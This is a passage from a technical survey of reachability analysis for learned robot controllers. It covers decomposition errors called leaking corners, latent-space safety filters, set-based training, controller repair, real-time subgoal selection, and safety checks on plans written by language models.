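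#### Leaking corners

Some systems divide into subsystems with no missing variables, but the subsystems share a limit on control. Suppose a robot can move in any direction at up to 1 metre per second, and its subgoal is the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Separate analyses of x and y each assume that the robot can use its full speed along that axis. With 0.2 seconds available, each accepts coordinates between −1.2 and 1.2, so combining them certifies the point (1.2, 1.2). But the nearest corner of the subgoal is 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28 metres away, and the robot can travel only 0.2 metres in that time.

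He, Mariappan and colleagues, in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, define leaking corners as the states where the combined value differs from the true one. The error arises in two situations, and in both it is on the optimistic side:

- The robot has to reach several subsystem targets at once, as in the square.
- The robot has to avoid several regions, and the best action for avoiding one conflicts with the best action for avoiding another.

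If reaching any one of several targets is enough, the controls don't compete, because the robot can commit to one target.

In the example, the falsely certified area is about 0.6% of the total. This share grows with the time limit, because the true set extends the original square by a disc, while the computed set extends it by the square around that disc. Over long horizons, the share approaches 21%. If six coordinates shared one speed limit, it would approach 92%, because a six-dimensional ball fills only 8% of the cube around it.

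He and colleagues ran this example on a grid of 101 by 101 points. After ten steps of 0.02 seconds, 1,344 values, or 13%, differed from a direct computation by more than 0.001. Most of these errors are too small to change a yes-or-no answer, but an analyst who sees only the combined values can't tell which errors are large enough to change one.

The repair looks for points where the two subsystem values are nearly equal, because both subsystems need the control most there. It recomputes those points with the full equations, then does the same for their neighbours, moving outwards until the values stop changing. In the test, the initial search found 1,001 of the 1,344 points, and the outward spread corrected the rest. The whole computation took 0.17 seconds, half the time of the direct method.

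They also tested a six-variable model of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. After one step, 3.89 million grid points had wrong values, and the repair corrected all of them. The grid size is printed as 216 points, presumably a misprint for 21⁶, or about 86 million. For a horizon of 0.1 seconds, the computation took 263 seconds, about 95% of it spent on the repair. The repair code didn't run in parallel, so it could be made faster. But if the grid does have 21 points per axis, they are 0.25 metres apart in position, and even at the highest speed on the grid the quadrotor moves only 0.2 metres in 0.1 seconds, less than the distance between neighbouring points. The repair also works on the full six-dimensional grid, so the method again needs enough memory for the whole grid.

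These methods test whether some controller could reach the subgoal. With a trained controller, the subsystems can't choose conflicting actions, because the network computes a single action from the full state. But the network usually takes every variable as input, so each subsystem depends on the others. The analyst then has to treat the variables outside a subsystem as disturbances, which can make the bounds on the action very loose.

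### Reachability in a latent space

Some robots have no short list of state variables. A robot that must not spill a drink would need equations for the liquid, and it may have only a camera image to work from. In such cases, a world model uses an encoder to compress each image into a list of numbers called a latent, and a network to predict the next latent from the current one and an action.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to latents. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples, is negative for latents that represent a failure. The value function then satisfies

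V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) },

where f predicts the next latent and a is the action. If V is negative, even the best actions lead to a failure in the model. At run time, a filter checks each action the robot proposes and replaces it if the value would fall too low.

The latent in that work has 544 dimensions, too many to solve the equation exactly. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains, researchers instead learn V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using a discounted version of the equation. The encoder, the predictions, the definition of failure and the value function are therefore all learned, and each can be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that a world model can hallucinate in situations unlike its training data, and that the filter depends on these imagined futures both in training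 and when making decisions.

Even the failure set can change while the robot runs. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user supplies an image of something to avoid, and the filter treats latents as failures if their similarity to that image passes a calibrated threshold. A planner could specify a subgoal by image in the same way, but the resulting set would depend on similarity in the encoder's latent space, which may not match what a person would judge similar.

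#### States that share a latent

A valid proof about latent states could still be wrong about the robot. In the extreme case, an encoder that maps every image to zero lets the world model predict the next latent without error. But a robot in a doorway then has the same latent state as one that has hit the wall, so any statement proved about the first applies equally to the second.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study this problem for less extreme encoders. They call the set of all states that share a latent its fiber. A certificate on the latent needs two safety margins before it applies to the real system. One is proportional to the error of the latent predictions. The other, called the fiber defect, is the most that safety can fall from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state in the same fiber:

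D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)],

where h measures safety, x_z is the reference state, and x ranges over the reachable states in the fiber.

For example, let h be a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a collision. If the reference state is 0.5 metres clear and the worst state in its fiber is 0.1 metres clear, the defect is 0.4, and the certificate holds with 0.1 metres to spare. If the fiber also contains a state with h = −0.1, the defect is 0.6 and the latent can't be certified. A better prediction network wouldn't help, because the encoder maps both states to the same latent.

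Some of this information is missing from the image. In a sharp still image, a cart that reaches the doorway at 1.2 metres per second looks the same as one that arrives at 0.5, although only the slower cart can stop before the wall. Mootz and colleagues prove that a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but not information missing from the observation. The cart therefore needs a speed sensor or several images in a row.

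#### Measuring the overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which a robot with a camera usually doesn't have. Mootz and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of merged states from recorded transitions. They label a transition unsafe if a fixed backup policy, such as braking, can no longer recover after it. They group transitions with similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

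Suppose 300 of 1,000 safe transitions fall in cells that also contain a recorded hazard. The overlap is 30%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least those 300 to refuse every recorded hazard. The overlap depends on cell size. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero however bad the encoder was, so a comparison between encoders is fair only at the same resolution.

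They compared three ways of using safety labels in a navigation task where a robot receives images of 64 by 64 pixels:

- train a classifier on top of an existing world model;
- include the labels when training the world model;
- train a separate encoder on the labels alone.

The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. At the same guaranteed level of safety, its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

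The guarantee comes from conformal prediction. The filter gives each action a risk score and rejects the action if the score reaches a threshold. To accept at most 5% of hazards, the developer needs at least 19 hazardous examples held out from training. With 199 examples, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among them. The bound holds for any encoder and classifier, even bad ones, but a bad filter will usually reject more safe actions.

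This guarantee is much weaker than enclosing every run. It applies to one decision at a time, so if a planner proposed 20 hazardous actions and the errors were independent, the filter would accept at least one with a probability of up to 64%. The guarantee also requires that the hazards in use come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and that the backup policy keeps the robot safe. Finally, the theorem covers only avoidance, so a robot could satisfy it by braking all the time and never reaching a subgoal.

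### Controllers that act on camera images

To enclose every run of a camera-driven robot, a tool first needs the set of images the robot could receive. A box that lets each pixel vary by a small amount models sensor noise well but movement poorly. If the robot moves slightly and the edge of a dark door frame shifts by one pixel against a white wall, the pixels along that edge go from one extreme of brightness to the other. A box that contains both images also contains every combination of brightnesses in between for those pixels, and almost none of these combinations is a view of the door.

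The right set is {g(s) : s ∈ S}, where S is the set of possible states and g is the camera, which turns a state into an image. For a robot with a position and a heading, this set has only three dimensions, although it curves through a 12,288-dimensional space. But g depends on lighting, textures and everything else in view, so nobody has a simple formula for g.

Laser sensors are easier because geometry determines the distance from the car to each wall. Ivanov and colleagues could therefore include a model of the laser in their proof for the racing car. The number of readings is still a limit, though. The full scanner produces 1,081, but the verification tools in their case study could handle only about 40, and the controllers they verified used only 21.

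For a camera, a generative model can take the place of the geometry. It is a network G(s, w) that produces an image from the state s and a few extra numbers w, which stand for things like lighting. Joining it to the controller π gives

u = π(G(s, w)).

A tool can treat this as one large network. It has five inputs (three state variables and two extra numbers) instead of 12,288, so the methods for bounding ordinary controllers apply. But the combined network is much deeper than the controller alone, so the bounds are looser and take longer to compute.

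The proof also covers only images that the generator can produce. If the training images contain no glare, the generator is unlikely to produce any, and the result doesn't apply when sunlight causes glare. An analyst could try to cover the missing images by proving that every real image is within some error e of a generated one in every pixel, and then letting each pixel of the generated images vary by up to e. But small errors add up over so many pixels. A unit in the first layer that gives every pixel a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 can change by up to 123e. If e is 1% of the brightness range, that is 1.23 times the full range of a pixel. Proving that e is large enough would also require evidence about every scene the robot might encounter, which raises the same problem as bounding the error of a learned forward model.

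Camera-based controllers, such as those of Neary, Samyal and colleagues, often have only statistical support instead.

Another approach is to bound the network's output error and leave the images out of the analysis. In Li's navigation system, a network predicts a waypoint (the subgoal) from an image, and a conventional planner uses the equations of motion to reach it. Li computed the training examples by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with an added disturbance to represent the network's future errors. In these examples, the robot therefore stays nearer the middle of narrow openings.

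In 200 simulated navigation tasks, this system succeeded more often than the alternatives Li tested, and its advantage was greatest where the path passed within 0.2 metres of an obstacle. Without the disturbance, the robot arrived sooner but failed more often. Li also ran the system on a real robot in university buildings. These results show that planning for perception errors makes a robot more reliable, but they don't certify the trained network. Certifying it would require proving that its error stays within the assumed disturbance for every image the robot could receive.

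## Using the check in training and while the agent runs

When a proof fails, the computed set extends outside the subgoal or touches an obstacle. The analyst can then retrain the controller so that its sets stay small, patch it where the failure began, or leave it unchanged and let the planner look for a different subgoal while the robot is moving.

### Training for small reachable sets

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a controller should output −0.5x. One network computes 10x and 10.5x in two hidden units and subtracts the second from the first. The box method bounds this network's output to [−10.5, 10]. If a network instead has a single hidden unit that computes x and an output weight of −0.5, the method gives the exact range, [−0.5, 0]. Ordinary training does not favor the second network,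 because both give the same actions.

Set-based training adds a penalty for large computed sets. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, minimise

L = L_pred + λ × average of log(1 + V),

where L_pred is the usual prediction error, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and V is the sum of the computed set's widths over all state variables and time steps. The logarithm stops a few huge sets from dominating. A run with V = 2,000 costs about seven times as much as a run with V = 2, instead of a thousand times. Early in training the sets can still grow so large that the penalty is hard to optimise, so training starts with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon. Over the same period, the starting sets shrink from a larger size to the intended one.

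Shen and Chou apply this penalty to both controllers and forward models, but it is riskier for forward models. A controller that keeps its sets small can hold the robot closer to its path, while a forward model with small sets may just underestimate how far real runs spread apart. The prediction error counteracts this, but only at the recorded states.

Another option is to compute the sets first and then train a network to follow them. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) work backwards along a planned path to the target, computing a zonotope around each point. They compute the zonotopes so that from any state in one, some permitted action leads into the next, whatever the disturbance. They then train the network to steer towards the centre of the next zonotope.

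The zonotopes guarantee only that a suitable action exists. The trained network might choose a different one, so Xu and colleagues use conformal prediction to give the network a statistical guarantee. A stricter test would enclose the network's next states from each zonotope and check that the enclosure lies inside the following zonotope. If every check succeeded, the chaining condition would prove that the agent arrives.

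*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies set-based training to a camera-driven policy. During training, it passes a small zonotope around the encoded image through the policy and encloses the resulting actions. Conformal prediction then bounds how much the actions change when the camera moves to a new position drawn from a fixed distribution. Small changes in the actions make arrival more plausible, but the bound does not cover where those actions take the robot.

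### Making the enclosure differentiable

To reduce V by gradient descent, the training program has to know how each network weight affects the width of the set. Shen and Chou built a tool for this, called DiffReach, which runs on graphics processors. Most older tools use Taylor models whose polynomials vary in size, which suits these processors badly. DiffReach gives every Taylor model the same shape:

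F(z) = c + Az + Bτz + I.

Here z contains the state variables and the time τ, c is the centre, and I is the error interval. The matrix A keeps the linear relations between variables, while B captures some curvature over time. For a system with 72 state variables, A and B have 5,256 entries each, whereas keeping every product of two variables would take about 194,000 coefficients. DiffReach includes the curvature it leaves out in I, so the result is still sound but may be looser.

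A neural network's output has to take the same form. CROWN normally gives separate lower and upper lines, but DiffReach requires them to have the same slope, so that the gap between them becomes the error interval. For a ReLU with an input z in [−1, 2], this gives (2/3)z + [0, 2/3]. In the small two-input network used earlier, the shared slope widens the output range from [−0.67, 2] to [−0.67, 2.33].

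DiffReach preserves the link between state and action from one step to the next. According to Shen and Chou, earlier combinations of Taylor models and CROWN typically convert the set to plain intervals before passing it to the network. DiffReach instead treats the error interval as an additional input to the network, so the network's bounds still depend on the original variables.

On a network with three layers of 96 units, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a standard CROWN analysis over ten steps, but its sets were slightly looser. On a quadrotor with known equations, it took about as long as immrax and produced much tighter sets. In some tests, up to 95% of immrax's sets became infinitely large. Splitting each starting set into eight pieces cut the volume of DiffReach's sets from 92 to 28 and raised the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

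Two larger tests compare DiffReach's sets with 100,000 sampled runs:

| System | State variables | Simulated time | Computing time | Width relative to sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six linked quadrotors | 72 | 2 s | 0.20 s | 1.37 times, averaged over positions |
| Ten-joint arm, no splitting | 40 | 1 s | 0.05 s | 1.75 and 1.96 times at the hand |
| Ten-joint arm, 512 pieces | 40 | 1 s | 0.39 s | 1.53 and 1.44 times at the hand |

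Analysing the swarm takes little longer than analysing a single quadrotor, which took 0.14 seconds. However, the swarm is easier to analyse than one would expect with 72 variables, because the drones affect each other only through a spring-like pull towards the swarm's centre, and their starting positions and speeds vary by only 0.05. The arm has fewer variables and a shorter simulated time, but its sets are looser because each joint's movement affects everything further along the arm. The excess widths also multiply, so if all 18 position coordinates were 1.37 times too wide, the enclosure would have about 290 times the volume of the sampled box.

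Shen and Chou then tested set-based training on 1,000 random starting sets for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The training made the models and controllers only slightly worse at prediction and tracking, and it made their computed sets much smaller. The sets' volumes were also closer to the volumes covered by 64 runs sampled from the true dynamics. This comparison doesn't establish that the computed sets contain the real runs, because two sets can have similar volumes and lie in different places.

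Long horizons remain difficult. When the horizon was five times longer, the forward model's sets had a median volume 1.9 times that of the sampled sets. For the quadrotor's controller, the ratio was 18.6, and 42% of the sets became infinite. Splitting the starting range of roll, pitch and yaw reduced these figures to 6.2 and 24%. The ratios exclude the infinite sets, so they understate how much larger the computed sets are than the sampled ones.

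### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining changes the whole controller, so it may fix one failure and introduce another. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed proof to decide which actions to change. Their method, ReachECO, is named after the engineering change orders that chip designers use to correct a circuit without redesigning it.

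The action that has to change may come well before the collision. The cart that reaches the doorway at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.72 metres to stop but has only 0.5 metres. If it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, it covers 0.12 metres per step and has to start braking two steps before the doorway.

ReachECO finds such points as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forwards until one of them can enter an unsafe state.
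2. From that box, search for other actions that keep the cart safe.
3. If there are none, go back one step and look for actions that remain safe for one step longer.
4. Once every failure has a remedy, choose a single set of changes that satisfies all the remedies together.
5. Repeat the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

For a search over h steps, the condition is

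∃ a₀ ∀ B₁ ∃ a₁ ∀ B₂ …, with every step safe,

where B₁ is any box that can follow the first box under action a₀, and so on. The fourth step is necessary because two remedies may need different actions in the same state. ReachECO also records regions from which it has shown that no available action can avoid a failure, so that later searches can rule them out immediately.

This method needs a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of boxes, called policy cells, and uses one fixed action in each. The verifier can then use the exact action for each cell instead of bounding a network's output. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which are trained by gradient descent but can be converted exactly into a circuit of small lookup tables. A repair adds a correction to the output only in the chosen cells.

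Any controller that ReachECO returns is certified for the stated number of steps, or for all time if the reachable set stops expanding. The search always ends, but it may not find a repair. If it tries every action, it will find a repair whenever there is one that the verifier can certify with its over-approximations. In practice, there are usually too many actions to try them all.

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three tasks. In the first, a car had to avoid hitting a slower car ahead, and ReachECO certified all five trained controllers as safe for all time. For starting distances of up to 30, the repair took 163 seconds on average without a record of hopeless states, 29 seconds when ReachECO built the record as it went, and 3 seconds when it started with the exact set of those states. For starting distances of up to 100, a version that considered only full braking as a remedy took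 19 seconds. A rival method that fine-tuned the networks on the safety rule didn't make any of them completely safe, even in simulation.

The original controller for a car that had to steer past two obstacles was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs. The verifier still found a possible collision after three steps, and ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing the controller's action in 39 cells. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells. The experiment doesn't show whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the over-approximation was too loose. In either case, changing the action in cells the car rarely visits has little effect on its usual behavior.

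The third task was spacecraft docking, which no tool could certify from the full starting region in the 2025 competition. Kresse and colleagues certified three controllers of their own from a larger starting region, over more than 850 steps. Each took 15 to 65 minutes. The repair changed 3,309 cells in one controller and five in another, and the third controller needed no repair. This suggests that the type of controller mattered more than the repair. The competition's own network remains unverified.

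Under ReachECO's definition of safety, a run that enters the goal counts as finished, but a run also passes if it stays out of danger for the required time without reaching the goal, so a car that never moved could be certified. In the docking task, all the computed sets did eventually converge on the goal region. To certify a subgoal in general, an analyst would also have to require that no part of the reachable set remains outside the subgoal at the time limit.

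Repairing one stage's controller can also change the states in which the next stage starts, so the analyst has to check the chaining condition again before using the repaired controller in a longer plan.

### Scoring plans by their reachable sets

An agent can also use reachable sets to compare actions before it takes them. In model predictive control, a planner simulates many action sequences, picks the best, carries out its first few actions and then plans again from the new state. Shen and Chou's planner computes a reachable set for each sequence and scores the sequence by

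cost + C × max(0, −G).

The cost measures how well the agent does the task in the predicted run. G is negative if the reachable set violates a safety rule, for example by overlapping an obstacle, and C sets the size of the penalty. The planner can then use gradients to adjust the best sequence and shrink its reachable set further.

This score doesn't strictly enforce the rule. Suppose one plan scores 10 before the overlap penalty and its set overlaps an obstacle by 0.02 metres, while another scores 12 and avoids the obstacle. The planner picks the unsafe plan if C is 50, which raises that plan's score to 11, but not if C is 200, which raises it to 14. To guarantee safety in the model, the planner also has to reject the lowest-scoring plan if its set overlaps an obstacle.

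In the pushing task, a robot uses a cylinder to move the T-shaped block to a goal while keeping it out of a forbidden area. The state has five variables: the block's position and angle, and the cylinder's position. In the quadrotor task, the drone flies to a goal past a spherical obstacle. Shen and Chou compared three combinations:

- set-based training and reachable-set scores;
- set-based training and ordinary planning;
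- ordinary training and ordinary planning.

All three performed similarly with small disturbances or none. With large disturbances, the first combination succeeded most often, and the third did much worse than before, especially on the quadrotor. In one failed run, ordinary planning put the cylinder so close to the block that the two touched by accident, and the robot couldn't recover.

Shen and Chou also ran the pushing task on a Kuka industrial arm. The planner produced about ten plans per second, or five with the gradient adjustment, so the computation is fast enough to use during a task, at least with a high-end graphics card. They reported no success rate for this hardware demonstration.

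The guarantee covers uncertainty about where the robot starts, but not errors in the learned model. If the true starting state is within a fixed distance ε of the estimate, and the robot behaves exactly like the model, the computed set contains every possible run under the planned actions. To account for model errors, Shen and Chou suggest adding error bounds from conformal prediction, which would make the guarantee statistical.

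Both tasks show why model error matters. The quadrotor's planning model uses only its three position coordinates, so a hovering drone and one flying quickly through the same point have the same state in the model. Pushing involves contact, which Shen and Chou list as an unsolved difficulty for their method.

### Choosing a subgoal every tenth of a second

*Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) presents RusTReach, which uses reachability analysis to select the subgoal itself. A standard path planner first finds waypoints on a map, with a clear straight line between consecutive waypoints. A trained policy then flies the drone towards whatever subgoal it receives. The policy was trained in an empty space, so it has not learned to avoid obstacles.

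Every 0.1 seconds, RusTReach chooses a subgoal between the last waypoint and the next one:

1. It finds the nearest point to the drone on the line between the waypoints.
2. It places five candidate subgoals on the stretch from 5 metres behind that point to 5 metres ahead, without going past either waypoint.
3. Starting with the candidate nearest the next waypoint, it computes where the policy would take the drone over the next second.
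4. It chooses the first candidate for which none of the computed boxes touches an obstacle.

Each candidate gets 20 milliseconds of computing time. RusTReach starts with large time steps for a quick, rough result, then repeats the calculation, halving the steps each time, until its time runs out. Shorter steps give tighter boxes, so a later attempt can accept a safe candidate that the first would have rejected. If all five candidates fail, the program reports that it has no safe subgoal, and something else has to take over.

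Potteiger and colleagues ran the software on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, but simulated the drone. The simulation had 12 state variables and used a map of a neighbourhood 100 metres across. They compared five methods on the same 1,000 pairs of start and goal, using the same trained policy. In the table, collisions, timeouts and runs with no safe subgoal count as failures, and times are averages over successful runs.

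| Method | Failures, fixed obstacles | Time to goal | Failures, moving obstacles | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only, A\* planner | 33.8% | 13.5 s | 57.0% | 12.9 s |
| Waypoints only, RRT planner | 13.3% | 33.7 s | 15.5% | 33.7 s |
| Learned safety monitor | 0.4% | 30.5 s | 16.3% | 40.2 s |
| RusTReach, constant action | 0.1% | 18.0 s | 14.9% | 18.9 s |
| RusTReach, policy's actions | 0.0% | 18.0 s | 6.6% | 19.7 s |

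The learned monitor, the closest competing method, draws a circle around everywhere the drone might go on its way to a subgoal, which rules out many safe subgoals. RusTReach checks only one second ahead and uses smaller boxes, so the drone reached its goal about 1.7 times faster than with the monitor among fixed obstacles and twice as fast among moving ones. RusTReach took about 8 to 11 milliseconds on average to choose a subgoal and never missed the 100-millisecond deadline.

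The fourth method, the constant-action version, assumes that the drone repeats its current action for the whole second. It failed more often than the full version among moving obstacles, which suggests that predicting the policy's later actions is worthwhile. The difference was larger in a narrow corridor with fixed obstacles, where the constant-action version failed in 54% of runs, the full version in 12%, and the learned monitor in 82%. The full version also had the fewest failures in tests with a simulated car.

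#### Boxes that can miss real runs

To save time, RusTReach evaluates the policy only at the centre of a box and applies that action to every state in the box, so it doesn't bound the policy's actions over the whole box. Suppose a policy steers round a pillar by moving 1 metre left if the robot's sideways position is below 0.02, and 1 metre right otherwise. For the box [−0.1, 0.1], the centre is 0, so RusTReach moves the whole box left, to [−1.1, −0.9]. But a robot at 0.05 would go right and end up at 1.05, far outside the computed box.

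The computed sets are therefore not guaranteed over-approximations. Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge that the central action is only a point estimate and report that it follows the real motion reasonably well. Real policies are usually smoother than the one in the example, and the boxes stay fairly small over one second. The first box also has no width, so the calculation doesn't allow for errors in the drone's sensors. A sound version would start with a box that covers the sensor error and enclose the policy's output over each box, as DiffReach does. This would take longer to compute and might not finish within 20 milliseconds on such a small computer.

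The 1,000 successful runs among fixed obstacles are still good evidence that the simulated drone fails in less than about 0.3% of runs there. But this rate is an average over the tested routes, and the 6.6% failure rate among moving obstacles shows how much the drone's reliability depends on its surroundings.

#### Safe subgoals that the drone may not reach

The test only checks that the drone avoids obstacles, so a policy that hovered in place would pass. The furthest candidate subgoal can be 5 metres ahead, and the drone would have to average 5 metres per second to reach it within the one-second horizon. RusTReach usually replaces the subgoal long before the drone arrives, so the subgoal mostly gives the drone a direction.

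To prove that the drone reaches a subgoal, RusTReach would have to check that a sound reachable set lies inside the subgoal's tolerance at some step. The planner would then need either nearer subgoals, which may slow the drone down, or a longer horizon, which gives the boxes more time to grow.

Avoiding obstacles for one second also doesn't ensure that a safe subgoal will exist a second later. A drone may stay clear of a wall for the whole second and still be moving too fast to stop before hitting it. One remedy is to accept an action only if the robot can stop safely afterward.

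### Plans written by language models

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues use this remedy in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025). A language model receives a text prompt with the robot's state and outputs a short series of control inputs. When the robot is near an obstacle, a safety layer computes the reachable sets for those inputs. If a set touches an obstacle, the program adjusts the inputs by gradient descent. If this doesn't yield safe inputs in time, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan, which includes a braking manoeuvre.

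The safety layer analyses the numbers in the plan, regardless of how the language model produced them, so the same guarantee would apply if they came from a random generator. This avoids having to verify a huge network, but the guarantee covers only the current plan, and the layer has to recompute it for the next one.

Because the sets come from recorded runs instead of known equations, the guarantee requires a valid Lipschitz constant, a known limit on the noise, and recordings close to every state and action the robot might use. Hafez and colleagues estimate this constant from the data, which can give too low a value. They also assume that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it can brake to a stop within a known number of steps. The check covers only obstacle avoidance, so a safe plan that leads the robot away from its goal would still pass.

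Most language models that plan for robots write steps such as "open the refrigerator" instead of control inputs. A program can check such a plan symbolically, using each action's preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The validator in *SafeInferCom* (2026) reports whether a plan breaks a rule, is safe but misses the goal, or is valid. According to the paper, this check doesn't cover mistakes in translating the task, omissions from the symbolic model, or failures of perception and physical execution.

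Such failures are common on real robots. In *SLoSa* (2026), a desktop arm carried out plans that a symbolic verifier had accepted, but some failed because the arm wasn't precise enough to stack the blocks or because the stack rose above the arm's reach. *Verify2Act* (2026) uses a learned world model to check plans for a similar arm. Across the four methods it compares, 93% to 100% of the plans were correct, but 17% to 47% of the attempts failed during execution. Even the method whose plans were all correct and all accepted by the checker had a 17% execution failure rate.

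Reachability analysis could address part of this gap by giving each symbolic fact a set of robot states. "The door is open" might mean every state in which the hinge angle is at least 80 degrees. For each action, the analyst would have to prove that the controller takes the robot from every state that satisfies the preconditions to a state that satisfies the effects. The symbolic validator already checks that the effects of earlier actions provide the preconditions of later ones, and this check would then amount to the chaining condition. The proof for each action must also show that the action leaves other important facts unchanged, since an arm that places one block correctly may, for example, knock over another that the next step needs.

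Even a complete set of such proofs would depend on the translation being correct. If a user asks for "the cup on the table" and the program picks the wrong one of two cups, the proof may guarantee that the robot reaches the wrong cup. If the camera misjudges the angle of the door, the robot may start outside the set that the proof covers.

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) tries to account for uncertain perception by linking a vision-language model's confidence to the safety margin around an object. This is a sensible precaution, but a confidence score isn't a bound on position error. For example, 90% confidence that an object is a chair doesn't guarantee that the chair is within 10 centimetres of its estimated position. Someone would have to show how large the position error can be at each level of confidence before the margin could support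 a proof.
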